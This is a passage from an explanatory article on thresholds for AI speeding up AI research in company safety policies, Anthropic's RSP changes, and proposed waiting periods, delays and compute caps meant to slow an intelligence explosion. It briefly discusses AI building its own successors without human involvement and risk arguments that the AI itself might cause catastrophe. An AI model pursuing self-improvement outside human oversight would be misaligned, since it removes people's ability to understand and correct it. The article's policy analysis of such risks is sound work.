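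A company that doubled the pace at which it improves its models could meet Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's speed tests and still be far from meeting OpenAI's. But OpenAI also has a lower level, which covers AI assistance that falls well short of doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic's test for whether the rate of progress has doubled is "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in one year to meet this test, because two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9.

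To meet the policy's threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend also has to point to further acceleration. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold doesn't apply if AI is only keeping progress from slowing down.

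Cotra compares METR's estimate with the fastest earlier pace and concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed it by July, whereas Anthropic has said only that it might do so soon.

The two baselines can give different answers. METR's central estimate of a 2x speed-up would meet the threshold when compared with the historical pace. But part of that speed-up had other causes, and AI alone was multiplying the pace by only 1.7 or 1.8, which would leave Anthropic just short of the threshold under a literal reading of the policy. METR's estimate is too uncertain for the public evidence to settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

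Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically make Anthropic stop. If it published a heavily redacted risk report on a model that had crossed the threshold, it would have to get an outside review. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that state-backed thieves, malicious employees and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to doing so unilaterally.

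GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. Anthropic changed this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The company still promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold when the company clearly has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have good safeguards and its own are worse.

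### Attempts to slow down

Leaders of AI companies signed a joint statement in 2026 on having the option to buy time. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei makes more specific proposals and describes some steps that Anthropic has already taken.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Instead, he proposes laws that require risk assessments, testing by governments or licensed auditors, and evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. A government could also block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk was too high.

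His speed limit targets what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people intervening or understanding the process. After training a significantly better model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. During the wait, it could study the new model's safety, and its researchers could keep working with older models.

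*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. The company has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to areas such as alignment.

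Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited its staff's use of one model while it tested that model and strengthened monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The limit on internal use is more relevant here, because pausing a release does little to slow an intelligence explosion if the company can still use the model for research.

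Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |

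The six-week delay gains so little time because research continues, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since the delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

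A waiting period has more effect because it applies again with each new model. A 14-day wait hardly matters if a company improves its models twice a year, but if new models arrive every 18 days, the company has to do most of its research with the previous one. The estimates for the longer wait are generous, because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They also come from the same forecasting model whose predictions of how fast AI was speeding up research were wrong, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence.

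### Too weak or unnecessary

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and the United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

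Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Anthropic stays at the frontier partly so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but this also encourages them to race. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the benefit of spreading them justifies encouraging a race.

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how to enforce one. Amodei prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to build safer models. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, because regulators can't yet reliably judge whether safeguards are adequate. A cap would slow careful and careless companies alike, but it could work whether experiments or labour were the main limit on progress, since both experiments and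 AIs that do research need chips.

The case against any of these measures is strongest if, as Naam thinks, the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion. A general slowdown would then delay medical treatments and other benefits to prevent an explosion that wouldn't have happened anyway, and countries that didn't slow down would catch up.

This objection applies less to a waiting period than to a cap or a pause. Going without its newest model for two months sets a company back significantly only if that model contributes a lot to developing its successors.
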